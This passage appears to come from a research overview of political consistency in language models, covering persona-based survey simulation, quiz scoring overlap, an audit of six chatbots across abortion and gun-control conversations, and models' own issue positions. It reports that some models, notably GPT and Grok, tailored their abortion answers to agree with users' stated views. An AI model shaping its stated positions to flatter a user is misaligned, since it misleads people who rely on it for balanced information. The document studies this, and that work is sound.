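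The quiz itself could also be responsible, because many of its questions count towards more than one axis. Suppose agreeing with a question adds 10 points towards the economic left and 5 towards progress. A persona that changes only economic answers would then appear to change social views as well. This overlap also makes mixed combinations harder to reach, however a model answers. The study acknowledges this problem, and all its answers and weights are public, so other researchers could recalculate the scores using only questions that count towards a single axis.

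A model that does badly at combining left-wing economics with traditional values would be a poor guide to opinion in the many countries outside the United States where, as Malka and colleagues found, the two often go together.

### From abortion to gun control

A chatbot might also infer a user's position on one issue from their position on another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 7,500 conversations and six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A scripted user revealed an opinion during small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the conversations about abortion, the user either expressed one of five randomly assigned positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, or revealed nothing. The user also asked about gun control,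 on which they had given no opinion.

Only Grok adjusted its answers on gun control to the user's position on abortion. The other systems had the information to do the same, since they correctly inferred the user's general ideology from that position when asked to place it on a scale from 0 to 10. So a system can encode that opinions on abortion and guns tend to go together without using this when it answers.

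The result is most informative for GPT, which clearly adapted its answers on abortion to agree with users on both sides but did not do this on guns. Gemma refused to take a position on abortion for any user, and Claude took one for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. If these two models were equally reluctant to take a position on gun control, the user's identity could have little effect on their answers. Timoneda counts refusals as a separate outcome partly for this reason.

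Grok's behaviour does not establish that abortion and guns share a direction inside the model, because Grok may instead infer that a user is conservative and adjust its answers to suit conservatives. On abortion, it accommodated conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers. A single direction that simply carried the user's position from one issue to the next should work equally well for both sides. The behaviour can also change quickly, since the earlier Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion too.

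A model could accurately infer something about a user's position on one issue from their position on another. If positions on abortion and guns correlate at 0.3 among users, the best guess about a user's position on guns shifts by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation on abortion. A larger shift would overstate how consistent users' positions are, as simulated surveys do.

Bang and colleagues ran a related experiment with messages instead of identities. Their simulated respondents read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then rated federal spending in all five areas. On average, a message changed real people's answers on its own subject by 0.10 standard deviations and those of Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64, so the simulated people were too easy to persuade. The pattern of effects across all messages and spending areas was similar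 for the two groups, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the study does not report separately how much each message affected the other areas, so it is unclear whether simulated people carry a change over to other issues more than real people do, which would be dynamic constraint in Converse's sense.

### Models' own positions by issue

A model also takes positions without an assigned persona. Researchers can't measure constraint as a correlation from one set of answers, because a correlation needs more than one respondent. They can still check whether the model's positions on different issues all fall on the same side of the left-right axis.

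An average can hide this, as it does for voters with mixed views. The average squared distance from the centre distinguishes mixed positions from moderate ones:

average squared position = (average position)² + variance across issues

A model at 1 on guns and −1 on health care has the same average position as a model at 0 on both, but the spread of its positions is 1 rather than 0. Aldahoul and colleagues studied this problem in a 2025 paper whose title calls language models "often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent". *Auditing Alignment Controllability* summarises their finding that models which look moderate overall can have extreme views on particular topics that cancel out. The models' positions varied more across issues than legislators' did but less than voters' did, and by this measure more variation means more loosely connected positions.

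This is consistent with the evidence that simulated publics are too constrained. When a model plays a strong Republican, the prompt indicates which set of opinions to express. Without a persona, its positions may depend on what its developers taught it about each subject. For instance, training that makes a model firm on climate change and neutral on abortion would produce a combination of positions that no party or voter group holds.

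Neutral answers are another reason why a model can look moderate. In the 8values experiment, the models answered each question on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose the neutral option for 82% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for only 6%. A model that answers four out of five questions neutrally will be close to the centre on every axis, however it answers the rest. A score near the centre could come from moderate positions, opposite extremes or a refusal to take sides, and readers can only tell which by looking at the answers to individual questions.

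Six of the seven models in that experiment started on the economic left and the progressive side of social issues. Grok 4.3 was slightly to the right on economics (46 out of 100, where higher numbers are further left) and slightly progressive on social issues (59). Both scores are so near the centre that a few different answers could change this mixed profile.

The study described in the first section uses Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions instead of quiz questions. Its models leaned towards the side usually associated with the left on both the economic and GAL-TAN axes, which is consistent with either one left-right position or two separate ones. The correlation between the two positions across models wouldn't show which is right, because models that cluster together vary too little to reveal whether the positions change together. Motions that divide economic allies on cultural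 questions would be a better test, especially if the models' votes on them were analysed separately.
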